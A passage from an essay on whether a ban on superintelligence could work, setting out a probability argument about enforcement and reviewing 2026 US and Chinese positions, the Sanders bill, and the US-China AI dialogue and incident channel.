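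Superintelligence may be different, because its opponents fear that a single system could cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten separate projects try to break the ban and each has a 90 per cent chance of being stopped. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. Catching nine slavers in ten would have been a great success for the Royal Navy, but a ban on superintelligence with that record would probably fail. It might still gain time for safety research, which is most of what supporters of a pause want.

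### Washington and Beijing

At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". According to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

Congress may take another view. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Cappelletti gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January 2027. It had not left committee by late 2026, and many Democrats may prefer something milder. Trump could also veto it, and overriding the veto would take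 two-thirds of each chamber.

Chinese officials speak more favourably of international rules. On 15 September, a foreign ministry spokesman said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that China and the United States discuss global rules. Neither statement included an offer to stop or slow anything. The spokesman who spoke on 15 September had, a day earlier, responded to American calls for a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

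At a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese specialists also rejected a slowdown. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, as saying that "development is paramount". But Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei wants a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. The two proposals overlap enough to give negotiators a starting point, if their governments wanted one. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, though Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

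After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China both announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in or by November, but do not limit what either country's developers may build. An incident channel is useful in the same way as a British captain's report to Washington was, because the other government learns of the problem and then decides for itself what to do.

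Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the Shenzhen meeting that the talks would cover good ways to test advanced models and how to keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, do not seem to have held the expected follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, and by December it was unclear whether the dialogue or the incident channel was working.
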